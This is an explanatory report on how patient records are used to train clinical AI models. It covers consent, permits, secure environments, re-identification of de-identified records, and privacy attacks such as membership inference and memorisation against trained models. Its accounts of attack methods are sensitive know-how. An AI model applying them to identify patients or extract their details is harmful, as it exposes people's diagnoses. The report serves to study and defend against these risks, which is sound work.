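# Governing the use of patient records to train clinical AI models

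## Why patient records are reused to train models, and who can permit it

A clinical AI model is a program that interprets scans or doctors' notes, estimates a patient's risk of disease, or forecasts what will happen to a patient next. Developers train the model by running it on many past cases and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit what happened. Most of these cases come from patient records, which hospitals, general practices, laboratories and insurers created to treat people and settle bills. Few patients expected the information they gave to be used to develop software. Somebody therefore has to decide whether developers may use the records, and on what terms.

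The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets up the European Health Data Space, a common system for sharing health records. It defines primary use as processing health data to provide care to the person the data describe, together with related social, administrative and reimbursement services. Secondary use here means using health records for anything other than that patient's care. Training a model is therefore secondary use, while using the finished model to care for a patient is primary use, even if the same hospital does both.

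The data controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is legally responsible for that use. For a hospital's records, this is normally the hospital. A developer generally becomes a controller if it takes a copy of the records and chooses what to build with them, but not if it works strictly on the hospital's instructions. Other controllers also hold useful data. Raj (2026) points out in *Understanding the European Health Data Space* that insurers keep their own files on consultations, prescriptions and tests, and that wearable devices now add readings of heart rate and sleep.

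The controller's obligations depend partly on how easily a record can be traced to a person. Named data include the patient's name, address or health-service number. In pseudonymised data, the controller has replaced these identifiers with codes, but someone with the key, or with enough outside knowledge, could still identify the patient. Anonymous data can't be traced to anyone by any means that a person is reasonably likely to use. The legal tests for distinguishing pseudonymised from anonymous data are harder to apply than these definitions suggest.

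### Why developers want records at all

Textbooks and journal articles are much easier to get than patient records. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) compared the training data of general-purpose medical models and found that most had learned from publications, web pages and exam questions. Many had also been trained on real notes or scans. But the only major class of models that had learned from real treatment outcomes (what doctors did to a patient, paired with what happened afterwards) was the one built solely on health records. Although Kaul and Khurshid are campaigning for wider use of such data, their reasoning is sound, because outcomes come later than treatments and only a source that follows the same person over time contains both.

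A patient record that covers a period of time also contains the outcomes a model can be trained to predict, so nobody has to run a new study to collect them. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), the model receives a patient's notes up to some point and has to predict something that the later notes show.

A blood test appears in a patient's record because a doctor was already worried enough to order it. The later events in a record are therefore "not purely biological", as *Medical world models* (2026) puts it, and a model can learn a hospital's habits as well as the course of a disease.

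### Four kinds of model, and how much data they took

Image classifiers sort pictures, for example separating mammograms that probably show cancer from those that probably do not. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a test of one at two NHS screening centres. The developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to set the threshold at which the program recommends recalling a woman, and the researchers then tested it on 50,000 other women. Neither figure includes the images originally used to train the program. Classifiers of this sort have the best evidence of benefit to patients. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or ordinary reading. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support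 reduced their reading work by 44%.

A risk score is an equation that turns facts about a patient into a probability. In *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2025) built one that estimates the chance that a patient has any of 15 cancers, as yet undiagnosed. They used the records of 7.46 million adults in England and tested the score on another 5.4 million across the UK. They needed this many people because cancers are rare. Of the 7.46 million, about 130,000 had a new cancer within two years, and only about 2,800 of them had liver cancer.

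*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a language model trained at NYU Langone Health in New York on 180 million notes about 11.7 million patients, mixed with a much larger body of web text. Like other language models, Lang1 learned to predict the next word of a text. The team wanted it for tasks such as predicting death in hospital or return within 30 days of discharge, but it scored around chance on these tasks until they fine-tuned it, which meant training it further on notes paired with outcomes. After fine-tuning, a fairly small version beat general models of the time that were hundreds of times larger.

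The last kind predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a laboratory result or the passing of time. By predicting one event after another, it can simulate a patient's possible futures, and users can count how often an event such as a stroke occurs in them. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the Comet models, which were trained on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. The records came from Cosmos, a pool of records contributed by 310 health systems that use software from the company Epic.

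The teams mostly used whatever records they could get, so none of these figures is a minimum. Comet's predictions kept improving as the model and the data grew together, and performance on most tasks had not yet plateaued. Developers of such models therefore have no obvious point at which to stop asking for records.

### From the hospital database to a working model

Training models on patient records can lead to four harms. Someone may gain unauthorized access to the records, extract patient details from the finished model, or use the data or the model for a purpose that nobody approved. The model may also work badly for some patients. Because these harms arise at different stages, no single safeguard protects against all of them.

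The project begins by extracting the records. At NYU Langone, the team wrote database queries, exported the notes as plain files and moved them to a computing cluster on the hospital's premises. This creates a second copy outside the system that controls which doctor may open which file. That copy can leak. A less noticeable problem is that the query may extract more data than the approved purpose needs.

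The next step is linkage, which joins the records that different institutions hold on one person. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland used general practice records linked to hospital and death records, and Cosmos merges each patient's files across its member health systems. Without linkage, the training data would not connect a general practitioner's record of a patient's back pain in March with a hospital's record of the same patient's cancer in June. But linkage also makes people easier to identify, because fewer people share a long history than a short one. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland describe their data as anonymised and Waxler and colleagues describe theirs as de-identified, yet both datasets keep a linked history for each patient.

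The NYU team cleaned its data by fixing punctuation and removing notes of fewer than ten words. For Comet, cleaning meant keeping only people who were adults at the start of 2012 and had at least two face-to-face visits within two years. Together with the other filters, this reduced the pool from over 300 million patients to 118 million. The age and visit requirements are reasonable, since a model cannot learn much from a nearly empty record and children's care follows different patterns. But if people rarely saw a doctor, or saw doctors outside the network, their records were less likely to be used in training, which is one reason a model can fail some patients.

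Training can add to the imbalance between patients. Developers of next-event models commonly join all patients' histories into one long stream and sample stretches of it. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) note in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* that this gives more weight to patients with longer histories. When they changed how histories entered training, without changing the model itself, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) rose by 9.3% in relative terms. Training also makes leaks possible, because a model may retain particular records as well as general patterns. Researchers call this memorisation, and repetition makes it more likely. The largest Comet model processed 1.7 trillion tokens (the units into which the team split events) from a dataset of 151 billion, so training must have gone over the same patients more than ten times.

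Testing can reveal a model's failures if researchers look for them. Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 on notes held back from later years, to imitate its use after the training data have aged, and on patients from a Boston hospital. They scored how well it ranked patients who returned to hospital above those who did not, where 50% is no better than guessing. Lang1 scored about 77% on New York patients and 66% on the Boston ones. Fine-tuning the same model on Boston's own records raised its score there only to 68%, which makes the drop less damning. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland checked their score by ethnic group and found that accuracy varied for the rarer cancers, where each group had few cases. Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks but left performance within particular groups of patients to future work, which is a serious gap for a model of this reach.

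Releasing a model lets other people use it, either by holding a copy of the weights or by sending it queries. Anyone with this access can try to extract patient details. They may also use the model for new purposes. For example, one version of Lang1 predicts which claims an insurer will refuse, so that the hospital can correct its paperwork in time. An insurer might find the same prediction useful for other reasons. Cosmos restricts its data and the tools built on them to the health systems that contribute, which reduces these risks but does not eliminate them.

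Finally, models need updates because patients, coding rules and the way doctors write all change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammogram reader. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. So a trial of one version is imperfect evidence about the next. If the developer obtains more records for an update, that is a new secondary use, often of new patients' data, and the original approval may not cover it.

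### Who says yes, where the work happens, whether the records move

Permission came from a different kind of body in each of three projects above. The hospital's institutional review board, a research ethics committee, approved Lang1. The breast-screening study needed approval from an NHS research ethics committee and a committee of the screening programme. A council elected by the participating health systems governs Cosmos. There are four main arrangements for granting permission.

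The oldest basis for reusing patient records is consent. The data controller asks patients whether it may use their records and uses only the records of those who agree. A weaker form is the opt-out, which lets the controller use a patient's records unless the patient objects.

Alternatively, a public authority decides on everyone's behalf. In the European Health Data Space, a health data access body decides whether to issue a data permit, which allows a named user to process specified data for a specified purpose. Organisations will still be able to arrange access between themselves by contract, because the European Union left such agreements untouched.

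A trusted research environment is a controlled computing system where approved users analyse records that they should not be able to take away. It is called a secure data environment in England and a secure processing environment in EU law. Its operator reviews anything a user wants to take out, which is called output checking.

In federated training, several sites train one model together. Each site keeps its own records and shares only model updates, the changes its records produced in the model's weights. Developers have begun to apply federated training to next-event models too, as in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026).

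These four approaches address three different questions, although people often discuss them as rivals. Consent and permits determine who gives permission, secure environments determine where the work is done, and federated training determines whether the records move. A project needs an answer to each question, however well it has answered the others.

In a hypothetical project, a university team wants to use records from five hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, hours before staff would otherwise spot it. The health data access body grants a three-year permit to train and test a sepsis model on records of adult admissions from 2019 to 2025. The hospitals remove the records of patients who have opted out. The team also wants genetic test results, so each hospital writes to its patients and includes those results only for patients who agree. Each hospital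 then places the remaining records, pseudonymised, in its own secure environment, where the team can log in and clean them but cannot download them. For training, a central server sends the current model to all five hospitals. Each hospital trains it on local records and returns the changed weights, and the server averages the five sets and starts another round. Staff check the results tables and the final weights before release. The hospitals need an automatic rule for the updates sent during training because these are too frequent for a person to read.

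Without federated training, the project could still go ahead if the hospitals copied their records into a single national secure environment, under the same permit and excluding the same patients who opted out. Without secure environments, the team might work on ordinary hospital computers with the same permission, but there would be much less control over what the team took away. Without the permit, the five hospitals would have to decide for themselves, as data controllers, whether to allow the training, probably with an ethics committee each. Federated training does not spare them that decision, because training on a record is a use of that record even if it never leaves the hospital.

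The trained model's weights are the only thing that everyone intends to release, so the access body should specify in the permit who may hold them and for what purpose.

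## When a patient record can be traced to a person

A pseudonymised record still contains many facts that other people know. A neighbour may know a patient's age, her street and the day an ambulance came for her. Privacy researchers call such facts quasi-identifiers. They don't name the patient, but a few together can single her out. Re-identification means working out whose record it is.

### Counting the people who look alike

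Take a postcode area with 8,000 residents. With two sexes, 365 birthdays and about 80 possible years of birth, there are 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date. If the residents spread evenly over them, each person shares a combination with 7,999/58,400 others on average, or about 0.14. The chance of sharing it with nobody is

(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87

so about 87% of residents are unique. Real populations are less even, which makes very old people easier to single out and people of common ages a little harder.

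The obvious remedy is to give only the year of birth, which leaves 160 combinations, with about 50 residents fitting each one. A person is k-anonymous if at least k people, including that person, share the same quasi-identifiers, and a dataset is k-anonymous if this holds for everyone in it. Removing the day and month makes the typical resident about 50-anonymous, and few models require exact birth dates.

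But a neighbour who also knows one admission date can usually identify the patient's record. Suppose that 49 other residents share the patient's sex and year of birth, and that one resident in ten goes into hospital each year, once, on a random day. Each of the 49 had a 1 in 3,650 chance of going in on the same day as the patient, so about 99% of the time only the patient's record fits. Clinical models learn from many more dates than this. The Comet models trained on nearly a thousand events per patient on average.

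A controller could blur or delete the dates too, but this approach has limits. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, point out that k-anonymity is hard to achieve in datasets with many attributes, since each extra attribute splits the groups further. Even when it is achieved, k-anonymity is not always enough. If all 50 people in a group have the same diagnosis, the neighbour learns the patient's diagnosis without knowing which record is whose.

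The best-known estimate of how many people can be identified from a few basic details comes from computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used 1990 US census data to calculate that five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode), sex and birth date were likely to single out 87% of Americans. The figure fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. Golle (2006) repeated the ZIP code calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got only 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's method needed to explain the gap.

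Golle's figure is probably the better one. In a later paper, Sweeney gives round numbers of 25,000 people per ZIP code and 56,940 combinations of sex and birth date. With those numbers, the formula above makes about 64% of people unique. Golle also found that the share falls to 4.2% when only the month and year of birth are given, and to 0.2% when only the year is given. The risk is fairly flat up to age 50 and then rises quickly, which is a particular concern for hospital data because older people are in hospital more.

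### From a unique record to a name

Even when a record without a name is unique, to identify the patient an attacker needs another source that links the same facts to a name, and the facts have to be correct in both sources.

In 1997, Sweeney showed how easy it can be to trace a medical record without a name to a person. Massachusetts was preparing to share the medical data of state employees, including Governor William Weld, with their names removed. Sweeney paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which had 54,805 people on it. Weld was the only one with his birth date, sex and ZIP code, and only one medical record matched all three, so she could identify it as his.

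Defenders of data release objected that such matches are never certain. A voter list leaves out people who have not registered, and one of them might share Weld's details. Most health datasets are also incomplete because they cover one insurer or one hospital network, so a matching record may belong to someone else with the same details, and the target may not be in the data.

Rocher and colleagues measured how much protection this doubt gives. They built a statistical model that uses a small sample to estimate how common each combination of facts is in the whole population, then applies the same formula as in the postcode example. They tested it on 210 populations drawn from censuses and surveys. When the model was trained on 1% of the people, about 5% to 7% of the records it rated as more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique. They estimated a 77% chance that Sweeney had correctly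 identified Weld's record. If the medical file had also given his number of children (five), the chance would have been 99.8%.

They also estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. To identify someone this way, an attacker would have to know all 15 attributes of the target, and the dataset would have to contain them. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how many patients an attacker could identify, but it does refute the argument that nobody can be sure of a match in a partial dataset.

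Sweeney's other experiments come closer to that. One used the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers make their DNA data public. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that 579 volunteers had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and that Sweeney identified 241 of them, or 42%, by name. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as matches. This rate of 42% is well below Golle's 63%, presumably because voter rolls and other public records miss many people.

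Another experiment used hospital data that Washington State sold to anyone for $50. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney searched local newspapers for stories about people taken to hospital. These stories typically gave the person's name, age and home town, and described the accident. Of 81 cases, 35 each matched exactly one of the state's 648,384 hospital records, and a third party confirmed every match. Washington then restricted the detailed version of the data to applicants who pass a review.

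In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated this in two more states. They matched 69 of 244 people in the news to a single record each in Maine, and 16 of 47 in Vermont. When they removed the details on the US government's Safe Harbor checklist, the matches fell to 8 in Maine (about 3%) and 5 in Vermont (about 11%). These counts are small, but they suggest that the checklist removes most, though not all, of the risk from this kind of attack.

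### Few recorded attacks, and few reasons to record one

The main reassuring evidence comes from *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011), which found only 14 published attacks up to October 2010, six of them on health data. The attackers re-identified 34% of the health records on average, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 74%, and most of the datasets were small and poorly protected. Only one of the six attacks was on data de-identified to a recognised standard, and the researchers in that case correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%.

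Much of the argument that proper de-identification works rests on that last figure, but one experiment is limited evidence. Sweeney objects that the researchers only repeated the Weld attack on data redacted to stop it, and didn't try other strategies. Commercial interest also matters here. In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four authors consulted on de-identification.

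The two camps also use different denominators. El Emam and colleagues divide successful matches by all the records in the dataset. Sweeney's 43% in Washington is the share matched among people the attacker already knew something about. Divided by all 648,384 records, the same 35 matches come to about 0.005%, which is lower than even 2 in 15,000 (about 0.013%). A hospital releasing a database may care about the share of all records, but a patient whose employer knows the date of her operation has more reason to care about the share Sweeney reports.

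More re-identification attacks may have happened than the short list of published ones suggests. A person who re-identifies records for gain has no reason to announce it. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find customers in a cancer registry. Sweeney writes that a court sealed the method behind one successful attack and that more than 20 academic publications rejected her work on the Weld re-identification. Buyers of state hospital data often have to sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone. El Emam and colleagues recommend such agreements, but Yoo and colleagues point out that they also keep people from reporting weaknesses they find. Published work may also overstate how often attacks succeed, because journals have little interest in failed ones.

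In August 2016 Australia's health department published billing records online for 10% of the population from Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Within six weeks, a University of Melbourne team had broken the coding that hid doctors' identities, and the department had taken the files down. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), by Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague of that team, showed that patients could also be traced, without breaking any code, from facts such as their year of birth and the dates of operations or childbirths.

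The second case concerns UK Biobank, a research database with genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 volunteers. Some scientists had accidentally put parts of it online along with their computer code. In March 2026 the Guardian tested one exposed file with the consent and help of one volunteer. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026), the reporter found the volunteer's hospital diagnoses using her month and year of birth and details of one major operation.

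UK Biobank's chief executive did not accept that this was a failure of confidentiality. He told participants that the woman had chosen to share the facts that identified her, and that as far as UK Biobank knew, nobody had identified a participant against their will (Collins, 2026). Her cooperation means that no one's privacy was breached, but it has little bearing on whether the method works, because relatives, colleagues and ex-partners often know when somebody had a major operation. *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*, by the campaign group medConfidential, makes this point and adds that whoever finds the record through one known event can then read everything else in it. One volunteer's case can't show how many other participants could be singled out using two facts.

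UK Biobank has since conceded that it does not know the size of the risk. Its board set up an oversight committee after people in China offered its data for sale in April. In the committee's report, UK Biobank (2026) accepts that research on re-identification suffers from "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" and uses too many different measures. The disagreement between Sweeney and El Emam shows that the committee is right about the measures. The committee wants new outside research that accounts for rare diseases, remote postcodes, social media and the latest AI models. The more recent *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* rates risk using attacks published from 2000 to 2024, but it covers only tabular data and leaves out scans and signals.

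### Doctors' notes and language models

Most of these studies concern tables, where a controller can list the columns and decide which to make less precise. Doctors' notes are harder because a quasi-identifier can turn up in any sentence. Hospitals usually clean notes with software that searches for names, dates and addresses, but it misses some. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) concerns identifiers that the software missed and that were also absent from the reference answers used to grade it.

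Even perfect removal of identifiers would leave clues about the patient. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a note that mentions pregnancy and a love of dressage, from which a reader can guess the patient's sex and the sort of neighbourhood she lives in. They tested this on 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone. After cleaning the notes with a standard tool, they trained a language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time and did better than chance on all six.

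They then looked for patients who matched the guesses and picked one at random. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common answer. The model made the attack about 37 times more effective, but the attack still failed more than 99% of the time.

The 0.34% figure may overstate or understate the risk from a real attack. Jiang and colleagues gave their attacker a complete list of the hospital's patients with all six facts filled in, which few outsiders would have. But their model was BERT, a small language model from 2018, and it predicted only broad categories. A current model could extract a patient's job, accident and family events from the notes and search for them online. They did not test that attack, which would probably be stronger. Their estimate that a 0.34% risk would expose more than 800,000 city-dwelling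 Americans is much less convincing, because it applies one hospital's rate to the whole urban population. That assumes somebody has released notes on all of them and an attacker has the matching lists.

A second experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps explain why cleaning fails. They tested how well a model could identify a patient's borough, where random guessing would score 50%. The model scored about 83% with the full notes, 78% with the cleaned notes, and 59% with only the diagnosis. Because a medical model needs to learn from the diagnosis, no cleaning tool can remove that clue and leave the notes useful.

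*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) describes a model built to restore removed details, but its clinical notes were synthetic. An attacker also needs other data to match the notes against. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* found no published method that works when access is limited to vetted researchers who cannot bring in other datasets. This is a good argument for controlling where people use the notes, but it does not show that notes are safe when a developer can download them.

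### What the law counts as identifiable

European and American law treat this uncertainty very differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. To tell them apart, a controller must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, time and technology available. The legal status of the same data can therefore change over time. Britain has kept a similar test. Rocher and Morley write in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that the UK regulator treats data as personal if someone could re-identify them with public resources and standard investigative techniques. Under that test, removing names from UK Biobank's files does not by itself make the data anonymous.

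A hospital may be able to trace a coded record to a patient when the developer who receives it cannot. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this kind of situation in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a banking case. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The court ruled that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way to identify the people who wrote them. But they remained personal data for the Board, so it had to tell people, when it collected their comments, who might receive them.

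For health records, the ruling means that a hospital sharing pseudonymised data keeps its duties to patients, while a developer receiving the data may fall outside the GDPR if it can't trace the records to anyone. The developer can't simply assert this. If it could match the records to news reports or to other data it holds, they are probably personal data for the developer too.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient does. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that this goes further than the court did and would narrow people's protection. The existing definition, as the court has read it, applies unless and until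 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how hospitals, doctors and insurers handle medical data. It offers two ways to de-identify patient records. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of detail, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs and all dates except the year. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under expert determination, a statistician concludes that the risk of identifying someone is very small and documents why. This can let a hospital keep details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as the exact dates that may be needed to model how a disease develops over time.

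Safe Harbor protects well against the neighbour in the postcode example, but not completely. In an area of 20,000 people, about 125 share a sex and year of birth, and some 12 of them go into hospital in a given year. Safe Harbor removes the exact date, so the neighbour can't use it to tell those 12 apart. But the diagnoses remain, and if only one of the 12 had a motorcycle crash, the neighbour can identify him. This is why Yoo and colleagues could still match 13 people in data stripped to the Safe Harbor standard. The GDPR would require a hospital to consider what a newspaper reader could work out, but a hospital can satisfy the Safe Harbor checklist without doing so.

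### The American trade in de-identified records

Once a US hospital has de-identified its records by either method HIPAA allows, the law no longer restricts their use. The hospital may share or sell them, and developers may license them to train models. HIPAA does not cover state governments when they collect hospital data. Sweeney counted 33 states that shared or sold such data, only three of which protected it to HIPAA's standard.

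A developer can therefore train a model on American records with none of the four arrangements in place. The Comet models, for example, were trained on the records of 118 million patients in Epic's Cosmos pool. If those records are de-identified, as the developers describe them, HIPAA did not require anyone to ask the patients' permission, offer them an opt-out, apply to a public authority, or use a secure environment or federated training. The limits on who may use Cosmos come from its own rules, and another seller could choose to have none.

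Patients who object have little chance in court. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a former patient of the University of Chicago's hospital sued after the hospital gave Google several years of patient records for research on predictive models. The hospital had removed the names but kept the dates of service, which Safe Harbor requires removing. Dinerstein argued that Google could trace patients by comparing those dates with the phone location data it collects. The hospital's contract with Google forbade re-identification, and he did not allege that Google had identified him or tried to. In July 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because he had not shown an injury that gave him the right to sue. To do better, another patient would need evidence of re-identification, and the company that holds the records would have most of that evidence.

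## What a trained model can reveal about its patients

An attacker needs a copy of a record to trace it to a patient. Far more people are likely to have access to a finished model than to its training data, because hospitals and developers sell models, publish them and put them online. Training fits a model's weights to particular patients' records, and traces of those patients can remain even though the model contains no list of them.

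### Memorisation and three attacks that exploit it

Researchers have a fairly exact test of memorisation for models that predict the next event in a record. They enter the true beginning of a training patient's history, repeatedly take the model's most likely next event, and check whether the result matches what actually came next. If someone enters a woman's visits up to March and the model produces her HIV diagnosis in June, along with the right blood tests on the right days, it has probably memorised her record. This harms her only if someone extracts the information, and there are three main ways to try.

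Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. If a hospital trained the model on everyone's chest X-rays, the answer reveals little. But *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so an employer who finds out that a job applicant's record was included learns that the applicant has had cancer.

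In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts about a patient and uses the model to infer another. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis to distinguish attribute inference from ordinary prediction. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss. If it predicts tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, because one such patient in the training data had it, it exposes that patient's diagnosis.

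Reconstruction recovers the record itself, such as a scan. A head MRI shows the contours of the face, so someone who reconstructed one could match it to public photographs, even if the hospital had removed the patient's name (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*).

### How to guess who was in the training data

Membership inference works because models are often slightly more confident about cases they were trained on. An attacker who has a patient's X-ray submits it to the model and gets back, say, a 97% chance of pneumonia. The X-ray may just be an easy one, so the attacker also runs it through reference models, which are similar models they have trained or downloaded. The confidence of those models helps the attacker judge whether 97% is more typical of a model trained on this X-ray or of one that wasn't.

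Knolle and colleagues tried this attack on two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, one trained on images from Stanford and the other on images from a Boston hospital. They needed only one reference model, also downloaded, and no special hardware. They measured the attack's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the training data above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The attacks scored 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members all came from one hospital and the non-members from the other, so the attacks may have succeeded partly because a model is more confident about images from its own hospital. Knolle and colleagues reply that a real attacker would often face the same mixture.

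Federated training does not help against this kind of attack, because the attacker queries the finished model and can do so wherever the records were kept during training.

### Why an average score hides the patients at risk

Suppose an attack always succeeds against one patient in a thousand and does no better than guessing on the rest. Its average AUC is

0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005

which looks like complete safety, although that one patient has no protection at all.

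Knolle and colleagues therefore measured the risk for each patient separately. They used seven datasets, which included X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that for any record about 100 models had trained on it and 100 had not. If the two groups' confidence about the record has means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the AUC for that record is

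Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (They first convert confidence to log-odds, which makes the distributions closer to normal.) When the standard deviations are equal, the means have to be about 2.3 standard deviations apart to give an AUC of 0.95. Each patient's score was the highest among that patient's records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data.

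In every dataset, the attack worked very well against a small number of patients while its aggregate score stayed close to guessing. Taking each patient's highest score exaggerates the risk a little. With 100 models on each side, the standard error is about 0.04 for a record with no real exposure, so a woman with 18 such mammograms would score roughly 0.57 by luck, but luck can't explain scores near 1.

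The exposed patients tend to have unusual records. Leaving one ordinary X-ray out of a hundred thousand barely changes a model, because it learns the same thing from the others, but leaving out the only picture of a rare tumour can change the model's confidence about that picture a lot. Having several similar images of one patient also adds to the risk, because the images reinforce each other during training and give the attacker several attempts. In early experiments, Knolle and colleagues split the data by record, so a patient could have some images in the training set and others outside it. They found that this underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records.

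Among the most exposed 1% of records, mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common as in the whole dataset, even though the models had only learned to predict breast density. In the most exposed 1% of emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common than expected, Black patients 31% and cancer patients 18%. Records from small groups were generally more exposed, but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so rarity explains at most part of this.

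Larger models put more people at risk. With the smallest model, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more on none of the 16,523 skin photographs. That share rose with model size to about 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000, and finally 1 in 10 for the largest model, which was also much better at diagnosis. The 1 in 10 figure may not apply in other settings, because the dataset doesn't record which photographs belong to the same patient, and Knolle and colleagues didn't retune the training settings for the bigger models. They found the same trend on a much larger set of chest X-rays, but the attack was less successful.

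Researchers disagree about how much membership inference matters. Ziller and colleagues consider it of "very low practical relevance", because the attacker must already have the patient's record. This is a fair objection to many of the tests, since anyone who holds a woman's mammogram already knows a lot about her. Knolle and colleagues partly answer it. They blanked out everything in the emergency records except age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, and the attack still worked well on some patients. A relative might know the complaints, but would rarely know the exact blood pressure. Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis co-wrote both papers, and the threat is treated as more serious in the later one, by Knolle and colleagues. That seems right for a model trained only on people with HIV or cancer, because learning that someone's record was used would reveal the diagnosis.

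### Tests on models of whole patient histories

An attacker can get more from a model that writes out events or text than from one that only returns a probability. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Lehman and colleagues tried to extract patients' identifiers from a version of BERT, a small language model, trained on clinical notes. Simple probes failed, though Lehman and colleagues warned that stronger attacks might work. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reviews later studies, which found that general language models memorise rare and unique text at much higher rates than common text, and can do so without overfitting.

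Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's record, trained on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston hospital. In their main test, they entered the start of a patient's record without any codes for the sensitive condition and generated hundreds of continuations. They flagged the patient if a sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them. They flagged nobody when they entered only the patient's age. With the first 50 codes, they flagged 23 patients for infectious disease, 162 for substance abuse and 202 for mental illness. Between 41% and 72% of these flags were correct, depending on the category, but they covered only 2% to 11% of the patients with such a diagnosis.

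A correct flag isn't necessarily a leak. One flagged patient had a very low count of an immune cell that is often low in people with HIV, so the prediction was medically reasonable. Another was a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had a short emergency visit. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the continuations for this patient. Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as a failure because they see no relevant clue in the record, but people who drink heavily fall more often, so a doctor might also have suspected alcohol abuse.

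The researchers tried to tell whether the model had memorised a patient's diagnosis or learned a general pattern by changing the patient's age and running the model again. A memorised diagnosis should disappear when the age is slightly wrong. In the two cases they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction stayed much the same at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. They also entered diagnoses that occurred only once in the training data. Two of the results were worrying, but the codes entered were for dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, and anyone who knew those codes would practically know the sensitive category already.

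The study found little clear memorisation in this model. Its membership test, on 10,000 records, also found no significant difference between patients who were in the training data and patients who weren't. But this result is an average, so it can't rule out that a few patients are exposed.

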